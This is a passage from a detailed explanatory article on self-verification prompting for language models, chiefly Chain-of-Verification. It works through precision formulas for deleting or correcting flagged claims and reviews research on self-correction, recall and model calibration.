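The same experiments suggest a drawback. Advice that contradicted Gemma's hidden first answer moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Advice that agreed moved it by roughly the right amount. A model that overreacts to contradiction from "another source" will drop more false claims, but it will also drop more true ones when its verification answer is wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues report no comparison without the phrase, so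 its net effect is unknown.

When one model gives the same answer twice, the agreement is weaker evidence for a claim than agreement between two independent sources. The model may be repeating a mistake stored in its weights, and the cross-check will still label the claim CONSISTENT.

### Two correct dates and a false alarm

Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the cross-check with a draft about the Mexican-American War that mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845. The model generates a question about when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836. According to the paper, the cross-check should detect an inconsistency. But secession and annexation were different events, so the dates don't conflict, and the example unintentionally shows how the cross-check can flag a correct claim.

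Both dates are correct, since Texas declared its independence from Mexico in 1836 and the United States annexed it in 1845. The question is about independence, so its answer can't contradict the claim about annexation, and the model would be wrong to flag that claim.

A diagram in the same paper shows a longer version of the draft, in which the question makes more sense. This version adds that Mexico still considered Texas part of its territory, despite Texas's de facto secession in the "1835 Texas Revolution". The diagram also includes a question about the annexation. The model answers 1845, and the draft's claim about the annexation passes. In this version, the answer 1836 contradicts the draft's date for the secession.

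Even this error is doubtful. The revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence the following year, so the draft is imprecise at worst. The final text keeps the dates but drops the whole clause, including the statement that Mexico still considered Texas its own. The user had asked for the primary cause of the war, and this cut removes most of the explanation, because Mexico's claim to Texas connects the annexation to the fighting.

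Part of the problem is that none of the three labels fits an answer unrelated to the claim, so the model has to choose some degree of consistency. An obvious fix would be to add a fourth label, such as "not comparable", after which the model would leave the claim unchanged or ask a new question.

Better sources don't remove the problem. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) checked models' claims against scientific databases. One test covered band gaps, the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material. The database held calculated values, which run 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured ones, while the models had given measured values. As with Texas, the check was comparing correct answers to two different questions. It flagged 116 of the models' values as errors, but 107 of them were correct.

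### Deleting, correcting and rebuilding

After the cross-check, the model can rewrite the draft in three ways. It can delete the flagged claims and leave everything else, for example by removing Hillary Clinton from the list of politicians born in New York City. It can correct a flagged claim by replacing it with the verification answer, such as changing "Medicine" to "Chemistry". Or it can write a new text using only the claims that passed the check.

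If the model never wrote a question about a statement, deletion leaves it in the answer, while rebuilding leaves it out. Rebuilding also tends to lose the words that connect one claim to another, unless the extractor listed those links as claims.

Chain-of-Verification's rewriting prompt asks for a passage consistent with both "sources", which the model can produce by deleting claims or correcting them. It must do some of each, because recall on MultiSpanQA rose from 0.38 in the drafts to 0.46 in the factored variant, and deletion alone can't raise recall.

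Factor+revise comes closest to rebuilding the answer, and the paper suggests joining the consistent facts together. But it also describes a final prompt that includes the original draft, so the model could bring back a claim that the cross-check had rejected. The results on wrong drafts make this a realistic worry, at least for weaker models. A program that joined the consistent facts together would avoid this problem but produce clumsier prose.

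### Precision after deletion

Suppose a draft contains *N* claims and a share *p* of them are true, so *p* is its precision. The check has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The rewrite deletes everything flagged. That leaves

true claims: *N* × *p*(1 − *f*)

false claims: *N* × (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

In the new precision, *N* cancels out:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

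The ratio of true to false claims starts at *p* : (1 − *p*), and deletion multiplies it by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). Deletion therefore raises precision only if *d* is greater than *f*, meaning that the check flags false claims at a higher rate than true ones. If the two rates are equal, deletion shortens the answer without making it more accurate.

Suppose a draft has 20 claims, 12 of them true, and the check flags 60% of false claims (*d* = 0.6) and 10% of true ones (*f* = 0.1). On average, it flags 4.8 of the 8 false claims and 1.2 of the 12 true ones. Deleting the flagged claims leaves 10.8 true and 3.2 false claims. This raises precision from 60% to about 77% (10.8/14), but the draft loses 10% of its true claims.

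The same check is less useful on a more accurate draft. If 19 of the 20 claims are true, it removes 0.6 false claims and 1.9 true ones on average. Precision still rises from 95% to 97.7%, but the answer loses about three true claims for every false one, compared with one true claim for every four false ones in the first example. As models get more accurate, a self-check needs a lower false alarm rate to be worth using.

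A high detection rate is of little use if the check flags correct values just as often. Polat and colleagues checked formation energies, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, by flagging a value whenever repeated samples from the model disagreed. Detection rose from 19% to about 94%, but for Claude Sonnet 5, the check also flagged 94% of the correct values. Because *d* and *f* were practically equal, deleting the flagged values would have removed nearly all the values without making the remaining ones more accurate as a group.

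The example also assumes that every claim gets checked. If the extractor covers only 88% of claims, as Claimify did, and misses true and false ones equally often, the check rejects about 0.53 of all false claims and 0.09 of all true ones. Deletion then raises precision to 74% instead of 77%. Rebuilding from approved claims still gives 77% because it drops every unchecked claim, but it loses 21% of the true claims, compared with 9% for deletion.

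### When the correction is wrong

Correcting keeps the number of claims the same, so a bad replacement stays in the answer as a new error. Let *r* be the share of flagged false claims whose replacement is right. A flagged true claim will usually become false, because an answer that contradicts a true claim is normally wrong itself. (Even a badly matched question does damage here. Putting 1836 into the Texas sentence would give the wrong year for the annexation.) If every flagged true claim becomes false,

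*p*″ = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

In the 20-claim example, the check flags six claims on average, of which 4.8 are false and 1.2 are true. The outcome depends on how the model handles these claims in the rewrite.

| Treatment of the six flagged claims | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 12.0 | 8.0 | 60% |
| Delete them | 10.8 | 3.2 | 77% |
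| Replace them, *r* = 1 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 78% |
| Replace them, *r* = 0.5 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 66% |
| Replace them, *r* = 0.25 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 60% |
| Replace them, *r* = 0 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 54% |

Replacing a false claim with another false one leaves precision unchanged, whereas deleting it would have raised precision. Replacing a true claim with a false one lowers precision. At these rates, correction has to fix more than a quarter of the false claims to improve on the draft's precision, and about 96% to match deletion's. But correction also keeps more true information, so a user who minds omissions more than errors might still prefer it at *r* = 0.5.

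Polat and colleagues derived a more general formula, in which only some of the flagged true claims become false. They tested it on molecular formulas, where 22% of the models' original answers were wrong, the check caught 82% of the errors, and the repair worked 97% of the time. The formula predicted a remaining error rate of 4.5%, and they observed 4%. Repairs usually worked because each flag came with the correct value from a database. When the check flagged formation energies without supplying a value, only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again.

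Other results for models working without outside help are no better. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that when a model changed an answer on review, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time across 14 combinations of model, test and method. For models reviewing their own work, the range was 65% to 89%. If *r* were between 0.11 and 0.35, correction would leave the 20-claim draft with a precision of 57% to 62%, about the same as before.

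These were mathematics and science problems, and the model could see its earlier answer. Recalling a birthplace with the draft hidden may well be easier than finding the flaw in a proof. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model can produce a better answer when it flags one as doubtful.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened to every rejected answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. It then reviewed its own solutions, as did a different model, gpt-oss-20b. After each rejection, Gemini had one chance to revise.

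| Outcome | Self-review | Review by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 (*d* = 0.85) | 27 (*d* = 0.56) |
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 (*f* = 0.35) | 1 (*f* = 0.02) |
| Wrong answers put right | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answers replaced by another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Right answers made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Final number correct | 58 | 64 |

Self-review found more errors but corrected fewer, and its six-point gain could be due to chance. It would have done worse if Gemini had always acted on its own criticism. Gemini criticized 18 correct answers as wrong, but kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers.

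If Gemini had deleted every rejected answer instead of trying to correct it, the ranking would have reversed. Self-review would have left 34 right answers and 7 wrong ones, a precision of 83%, while the other model's review would have left 51 right and 21 wrong, a precision of 71%. So a check that rejects many answers can be useful for deleting but poor for correcting, although self-review would also have deleted a third of the right answers.

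The balance shifts against correction as the first answers improve, because there are more right answers to break. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, write accuracy after correction as

accuracy before × share of right answers kept + (1 − accuracy before) × share of wrong answers fixed

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.3% to 82.3% after it revised its own answers. It fixed 49.6% of its wrong answers and made only 11.6% of its right ones wrong, but it had started with so many more right answers that it spoiled more than it fixed. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Llama 3 8B fixed more wrong answers but kept fewer right ones when the prompt told it to look for errors, and a prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect.

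Repeating the process doesn't escape this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats both shares as constant from round to round, which means that accuracy approaches a fixed limit. Setting accuracy before and after equal gives

limit = share fixed / (share fixed + share spoiled)

For GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, the limit is 0.496/(0.496 + 0.116), or 81%. The model started above this limit, so further rounds would lower its score toward 81%. Llama 3 8B started at 62.2% on the same test, and its rates give a limit of 72%, so further rounds could raise its score.

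## Why might a model get a fact right when asked again?

Self-verification prompting depends on a model correctly answering questions about some of the facts it got wrong in its draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. On their Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B listed were correct. But when they asked it about each listed person separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

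### Two different questions

These percentages measure success at two different tasks. For the list, the model gets a profession and a city and has to produce names, while for the verification question it gets a name and has to produce a birthplace. A model could give the correct birthplace for everyone on its list and still be bad at coming up with politicians from Boston. So the 53-point gap doesn't measure how much better the model recalls a fact the second time.

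The figures show that Llama's answers contradicted much of its own list. It produced about 198 names across the 56 requests, of which 33 were right and 165 wrong. If it answered 70% of the 198 questions correctly, it got about 139 right. Even if these include all 33 correctly listed people, Llama gave the right birthplace for at least 106 of the 165 wrong names, or 64%.

The check may be able to expose even more of the wrong names, because an incorrect answer can also reveal an error. Suppose the draft lists a politician from Detroit as born in Boston, and the model, when asked for the birthplace, answers Chicago. That answer is wrong, but it conflicts with the draft, so the model would be right to delete the name.

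### The same fact, alone and in a group

A fairer test compares short and long answers about the same fact. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) built one called SLAQ in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long request for the same five facts. For the Punic Wars, the facts include when the first war took place, which two powers fought, and what Hannibal crossed Italy with.

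Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the 3,000 short questions one at a time and the 600 long requests separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short ones and 94.8% of the long ones. All but the two smallest models were more accurate on the short questions. But most scored between 30% and 50% in both formats, so the difference was far smaller than on the Wikidata task.

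Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that recall gets progressively harder when a model handles several requests at once. If so, asking for the fifth fact alone should recover most of the lost accuracy.

There are two other possible explanations. The fifth question may be harder, since the model that wrote the questions worked from an article and could have started with the article's best-known facts. The figures by position cover only the long answers, so they can't rule this out. The grader also marked a fact as wrong if the answer left it out, so some of the errors may be omissions rather than false claims. A self-check can't test a fact that the draft doesn't mention.

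Errors also came in runs. Accuracy on the next fact was 45% when there was no error just before it and 24% after three errors in a row. It rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, in which errors compound. That may be part of the explanation, and it fits the earlier evidence that models repeat mistakes in their context. But a model that has learned little about a topic will produce a run of errors even if no answer affects the next, and half the topics were chosen to be obscure.

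The most useful result for self-checking is that 73% to 78% of facts, depending on the model, were either right in both formats or wrong in both. Every model had more facts wrong in both than right in both. The paper subtracts the share wrong in both from the share right in both, which gives differences from −0.01 to −0.51. For a model with 75% agreement, −0.01 means that 37% of facts were right both times and 38% were wrong both times, while −0.51 means that 12% were right and 63% were wrong.

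That leaves 22% to 27% of facts that a model got right in only one format. The model got most of these right when asked about them alone but wrong in the long answer, so a second question can fix them. The reverse was true of the rest, so a self-check would wrongly flag them as errors. For these small models, a second question can therefore correct at most about a quarter of all the facts.

A model that is wrong both times may give two different wrong answers. The First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE, but in the paper's example, a model answers "264 to 243 BCE" in one format and "264 to 241 AD" in the other. Comparing the answers could reveal that the dates differ, even though neither is right.

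To find out what differs inside a model, the researchers examined 240 pairs of short and long answers from four small Qwen models. They switched off one component at a time and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the answer. They used these scores to assemble, for each answer, a small set of components that was enough to produce it. The two sets in a pair overlapped more when both answers were right (0.316, where 1 means identical sets) than when only one was (0.272). The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that a model can reach the same fact by different routes, some of which fail.

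### Facts that are stored but not recalled

SLAQ can't distinguish a fact that the model never learned from one that it learned but failed to produce in either format. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google Research and the Technion. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

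The researchers couldn't inspect the weights of commercial models, so they defined storage by behaviour. They gave the model the Wikipedia passage containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If the model could do this, they counted the fact as stored. They counted a fact as known only if the model could give it without the passage, in response to several different questions.

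| | Stored | Known |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The source passage up to the answer, typically about 100 words | A question with no passage |
| Tasks | Complete the sentence; answer a question placed after the passage | Four questions, with two wordings in each direction |
| Standard | More than half of the graded responses correct on at least one task | More than half correct on all four questions |
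| Thinking | Off | Tested both on and off |

The two directions are "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" The model answered every question eight times.

By this measure, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26% to 34% according to its results section. With thinking, the figure fell to 11% or 12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

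These results support the premise of self-verification prompting, but the definitions make the gap between stored and known facts look larger than it would be for a single good question. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two heavily prompted tasks, but as known only if it passes four unprompted ones. A model that always says correctly where Oasis first played, but can't name the band from the venue, doesn't know the fact by this standard, even though a self-check may only need to ask where the band played.

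The passage could also help the model work out an answer that it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by rejecting facts that a reader could guess from the passage and by turning thinking off, but a hundred words about a band still narrow down the possible venues. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training data, so models probably store a smaller share of facts from less prominent sources.

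Gemini 3 Pro stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but recalled them much less often. It stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. So when a current model makes a mistake about a little-known person, the correct fact may well be in its weights.

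### Why the direction of a question matters

The direction of the question also affected recall. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. This is a mild form of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" struggles to infer "B is A". Reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order when the models had four answers to choose from, so the models could recognise answers that they often failed to produce.

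The order in which a model learned a fact probably explains part of the gap on the Wikidata task. A biography usually names the person first and the birthplace second. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" follows that order, while "Name some politicians born in New York City" reverses it and asks for many answers at once. The verification question may therefore match the form in which the model learned the fact.

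Rewording the question seems to matter much less. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. A model that gets "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" wrong is therefore unlikely to get "What is Hillary Clinton's birthplace?" right. A planner would do better to start its question from the person or thing the source text usually names first.

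A model's ability to recognise the right answer in a list of options is not a good reason to use yes/no questions. A multiple-choice question makes the model compare the right answer with plausible wrong ones, whereas a yes/no question about a false claim shows it only the wrong answer. The earlier examples with Kishida and Kennedy show how readily a model can accept that answer.

### How thinking helps recall

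In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was only 5% to 20%, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve a fact it already has. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20.1 percentage points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

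A question like where a band first played has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help a model answer it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sets of 1,000 short factual questions.

The first explanation is that generating any text gives the model more computation before it has to answer. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With real thinking, accuracy averaged 27.9% and 56.9%. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the extra length mattered. But very long filler eventually made the results worse, and filler never fully matched real thinking when the model had many attempts at each question.

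The second explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model retrieve the right one. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model named the wrong man. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a new prompt with thinking off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, the lists of facts helped more than filler.

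Even with 100 attempts at each question, models found the correct answer to more questions with thinking on than off, and in some cases to nearly twice as many. A model is therefore more likely to recover a missing fact when asked again if it thinks before answering. If it also used thinking to write the draft, the draft already has some of this benefit, which leaves less for the check to recover.

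These results also suggest that factored checking may have a drawback. Hiding the draft stops the model from copying the draft's errors, but it also hides true statements that might have helped the model answer correctly. A model that reasons through each verification question can generate such statements again, though it may get them wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues examined that risk by having a model with web search check every fact in 100 samples of thinking for each question. On the harder set, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question. Samples with a false fact were still less likely to end in a right answer, although the raw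 figures probably overstate the effect.

Choosing only samples whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the easier one. These gains are modest, and the procedure needs a search engine to identify the true facts. A model working without outside sources would have to judge the facts in its thinking with the same memory that produced them.

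### When the second answer repeats the error

A model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A cross-check can catch these guesses but can't correct them. But if the model learned a false fact in training, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and the claim will pass the check.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer repeatedly. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more at random. If all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

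If this pattern holds for newer models, they will repeat a growing share of their errors, so asking again will help less even as the models become more accurate. But the largest models in the experiment are well behind the current frontier, so the trend may not continue.

The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings vary scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that changed between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, but still worse than it did on other errors.

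Agreement between a draft and its verification answers is weaker evidence when the answers repeat the draft's errors. Suppose a set of drafts contains 60 true claims and 40 false ones. If the verification answers agree with 54 of the true claims and repeat 16 of the false ones, 70 claims pass the check and 77% of those are true. An independent source that also agreed with 54 true claims but repeated only two false ones would pass 56 claims, of which 96% would be true.

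Another model may be a more independent source than the same model asked again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The two models come from different companies, which presumably makes their errors less alike.

Tan and colleagues repeated the same question, whereas a verification question asks for the fact in a different way. Some errors that persist through 15 repetitions might disappear if the question were reversed. The experiment doesn't test this, so it can't establish the exact share of errors that a self-check would miss.

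### Does a model know what it knows?

A model might also catch an error by estimating how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found early evidence that this was possible. They had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability that the largest model assigned to "true" was useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and larger models generally did better.

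The judgments were also fairly well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. Calibration means that stated probabilities match results, so about 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being right are correct. Without examples, calibration was poor and the probabilities tended to stay near 50%.

Kadavath and colleagues note that a model tends to rate its own samples as plausible, and that models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own. Showing the model several of its own answers helped with short questions. In their example, the model has to judge "James Monroe" as the third US president after seeing five suggestions, two of which are Thomas Jefferson. The other suggestions give the model something to compare Monroe with.

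Later results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, and that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words. On one task in *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered twelve factual questions and stated 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other, whether or not it was right. On another task, its confidence tracked its accuracy moderately well, and it gave only 10% confidence to its count of New York subway stations. A single model's stated confidence can therefore be more reliable on one task than on another.

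A model's confidence score may be useful but provide little information about that particular model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard. But when one model was confident and another wasn't, the confident model was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for overall ability. On a general-knowledge test, the average confidence of all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success better than Haiku's own confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.62).

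This is a smaller problem for self-verification prompting, because the model has to state the fact rather than predict whether it will get it right. Moran and Whiting found that confidence did seem to reflect a model's own abilities in mathematics, but only because some models solved the problem before saying whether they could, which they don't count as self-knowledge. In a self-check, though, the model is supposed to try the question, and doing so can produce evidence that a confidence rating lacks.

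A fresh attempt mainly shows whether the model answers consistently. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found that confidence may depend on nearly the same thing. They trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for their predictions after training.

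On questions close to the training material, the predictions followed actual accuracy. On less familiar topics, they followed how strongly the model favoured one option, even when that option was wrong. One model trained on medical questions gave high confidence to many questions in other medical fields that it reliably got wrong. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal difference between the two. Asking such a model for its confidence would miss many of the errors that repeating the question would also miss.

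## How large are the measured gains?

In the original 2023 experiments, Chain-of-Verification doubled the precision of one set of lists and raised the FActScore of biographies by 15.5 points. But the model initially got most of its list items wrong, and few researchers have since measured how much the method helps newer models that answer from memory.

### Llama 65B against its own drafts

Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023, for every stage. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included a few worked examples of the task (few-shot prompting). The baseline examples contained only queries and answers, and the self-check added verification questions and revised answers to those same examples. Because the model and examples were otherwise the same, most of any difference in results should come from the checking.

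The tasks vary in difficulty. Each Wikidata query has about 600 correct answers, so the model could in principle name only the people it was sure of. Each Wiki-Category query, on a topic like the endemic orchids of Vietnam, has only about eight. MultiSpanQA is normally a reading test, but the researchers withheld the passages. They scored the biographies with an automatic version of FActScore, in which a language model checks each fact against retrieved text.

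| Task | Measure | Draft | Best variant | Factored variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Precision | 0.17 | 0.36 (two-step) | 0.32 |
| Wiki-Category | Precision | 0.12 | 0.22 (factored) | 0.22 |
| MultiSpanQA | F1 | 0.39 | 0.48 (factored) | 0.48 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 71.4 (factor+revise) | 63.7 |

The paper emphasises the best result for each task, but no single variant produced all four of these results. Factored checking raised precision on Wikidata by 15 points, compared with 19 for the best variant, and raised FActScore by 7.8 points, compared with 15.5. The paper also gives some gains as percentages of the starting score, so its "23% improvement" on MultiSpanQA is a rise of nine points.

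The Wikidata gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The two-step variant left only about 59 names across 56 queries. If each name counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the variant's precision is about 0.24 to 0.48, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for the drafts. The true intervals are wider, because names in the same list aren't independent.

The mismatch in the two-step Wiki-Category figures appears in both the first version of the paper by Dhuliawala and colleagues and the ACL 2024 version. The listed precision would require about 1.88 wrong names per query instead of 0.52, so the count of wrong names may be a misprint. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) cites the experiment's factored result of 0.22, whose counts come closer to matching.

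### What the lists lost

On Wikidata, the two-step variant raised precision but also removed some correct names. The drafts averaged 0.59 correct and 2.95 wrong names per query, compared with 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong after the check. Over all 56 queries, the check removed about 127 of 165 wrong names and 12 of 33 correct ones.

That is more than ten wrong names removed for each correct one lost, but the remaining lists aren't very useful. They average about one name each, and nearly two-thirds of the names are still wrong. Because only 21 correct names are left, at least 35 of the 56 lists contain no correct name.

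Using Jackson and colleagues' scoring rule for short answers, each correct name adds a point and each wrong name subtracts one. The average draft scores −2.4 and the average checked list scores −0.3. Checking therefore brought the score most of the way to zero, but a blank list would score exactly zero, so by this measure the user would still have been better off with no answer.

The losses of correct answers were smaller on the other two short-answer tasks. On Wiki-Category, factored checking cut wrong names from 4.05 to 1.52 per query and correct names only from 0.55 to 0.52. Joint checking, in which the draft stays visible, lost almost half the correct names on the same task. On MultiSpanQA, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall also rose, so there was no overall loss of correct answers.

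The type of question may explain the difference. A MultiSpanQA question, such as who invented the printing press and when, has a specific answer that the model can correct. But when the model lists politicians born in Boston, finding that one was born elsewhere doesn't give it a replacement. The natural fix is to delete the name, which shortens the list.

### Shorter biographies with fewer errors

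The biographies have the best balance of errors removed and facts kept. The drafts averaged 16.6 facts with a FActScore of 55.9, and the factor+revise versions averaged 12.3 facts with a score of 71.4. Multiplying the score by the number of facts gives about 9.3 supported facts before the check and 8.8 after it. Unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. These counts are approximate because FActScore averages over biographies of different lengths.

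In the paper's second biography test, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the drafts. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, checked them, so the model was not strictly checking itself. The score rose from 45.3 to 68.6, and the number of facts fell from 15.6 to 9.0.

The table compares the losses in four tests. For biographies, "correct" means supported by the reference source.

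| Test | Correct items | Wrong items | Correct items lost | Wrong items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, two-step | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 | 36% | 77% |
| Wiki-Category, factored | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 | 5% | 62% |
| Llama biographies, factor+revise | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 5% | 52% |
| GPT-3 biographies, factor+revise | 7.1 → 6.2 | 8.5 → 2.8 | 13% | 67% |

These percentages are net changes. If the model deleted two correct facts and added one by correcting an error, the table would show a loss of one. The percentages therefore only roughly approximate the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

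In all four tests, the check removed a much larger share of the wrong items than of the correct ones, so it distinguished between them to some extent and didn't simply shorten the answers. But every draft had many errors, and the same check is less useful on a more accurate draft. If 95 of 100 claims were true, the check would remove about 2.6 false claims and 5.1 true ones at the rates from the Llama biographies, and about 4 false claims and 34 true ones at the Wikidata rates. A better model would surely have different rates, but the 2023 gains can't simply be added to its score.

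### Why a higher FActScore can mislead

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that the self-check raises Llama 65B's FActScore above those of ChatGPT (58.7) and PerplexityAI, a search-based system (61.6). But ChatGPT's biographies contained more facts, 34.7 on average. By the same multiplication, about 20 of these were supported and 14 unsupported, compared with 8.8 and 3.5 for the checked Llama biographies. A reader who wants to learn about the person might prefer ChatGPT's version, but one who plans to quote it might prefer Llama's.

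To test whether short answers have an unfair advantage, the researchers cut the biographies by Llama 2 70B Chat, which averaged 64.9 facts, to ten sentences. The score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. The test doesn't rule out that a model planning a short biography could gain an advantage by choosing the facts it is most confident about, because cutting a text after ten sentences just keeps whatever comes first.

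Another comparison in the paper shows how far deletion can raise the score. SelfCheckGPT looks for errors by sampling several answers and testing whether they agree. At the strictest setting of its adjustable threshold, one version scored 76.5 on the GPT-3 biographies, above Chain-of-Verification's 68.6. But only 3.0 facts per biography remained, and about 2.3 of those were supported. The drafts had about 7.1 supported facts, so this setting removed about two-thirds of the correct information. For their main comparison, Dhuliawala and colleagues chose settings that kept about six facts, which was fairer than using the highest-scoring setting.

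Liu and colleagues measured twelve newer models on both precision and recall and found that the most precise models didn't necessarily have the highest recall. A self-check that raises precision could therefore make a model look better than its competitors even if the model leaves out more of what the user asked for.

The biography gains also require many prompts. In the worst case, factor+revise needs 1 + *s* + 2*f* prompts for a draft with *s* sentences and *f* facts: one to write the draft, one per sentence to plan the questions, and two per fact to answer the question and do the cross-check. A draft with 8 sentences and 17 facts would need 43 prompts.

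The check improved biographies of both obscure and famous people. PerplexityAI still did better than Llama with the check on the most obscure people, but worse on well-known ones.

### A larger model checks and another writes

In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) built a closed-book chain around a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. They mainly studied whether a model can write a text using only the claims it is given, and they trained a small model, PIC-LM, from Llama 3.1 8B to do this. The chain was one of their tests of whether that skill is useful in practice.

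The 70B model writes a draft and turns its claims into verification questions. It then answers each question five times without seeing the draft. The method keeps a claim only if it matches the majority answer. In one example, the draft lists Zoe Lofgren among politicians born in San Jose, California, but the model's majority answer to the verification question is San Mateo, so the method drops the claim. A model then writes a new answer from the original request and the remaining claims.

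He and colleagues kept the first three stages fixed and changed only the model that wrote the final text. They tested the chain on a birthplace task modelled on the Wikidata one and on QAMParI, a set of questions that each have several answers, such as which books Pauline Baynes illustrated.

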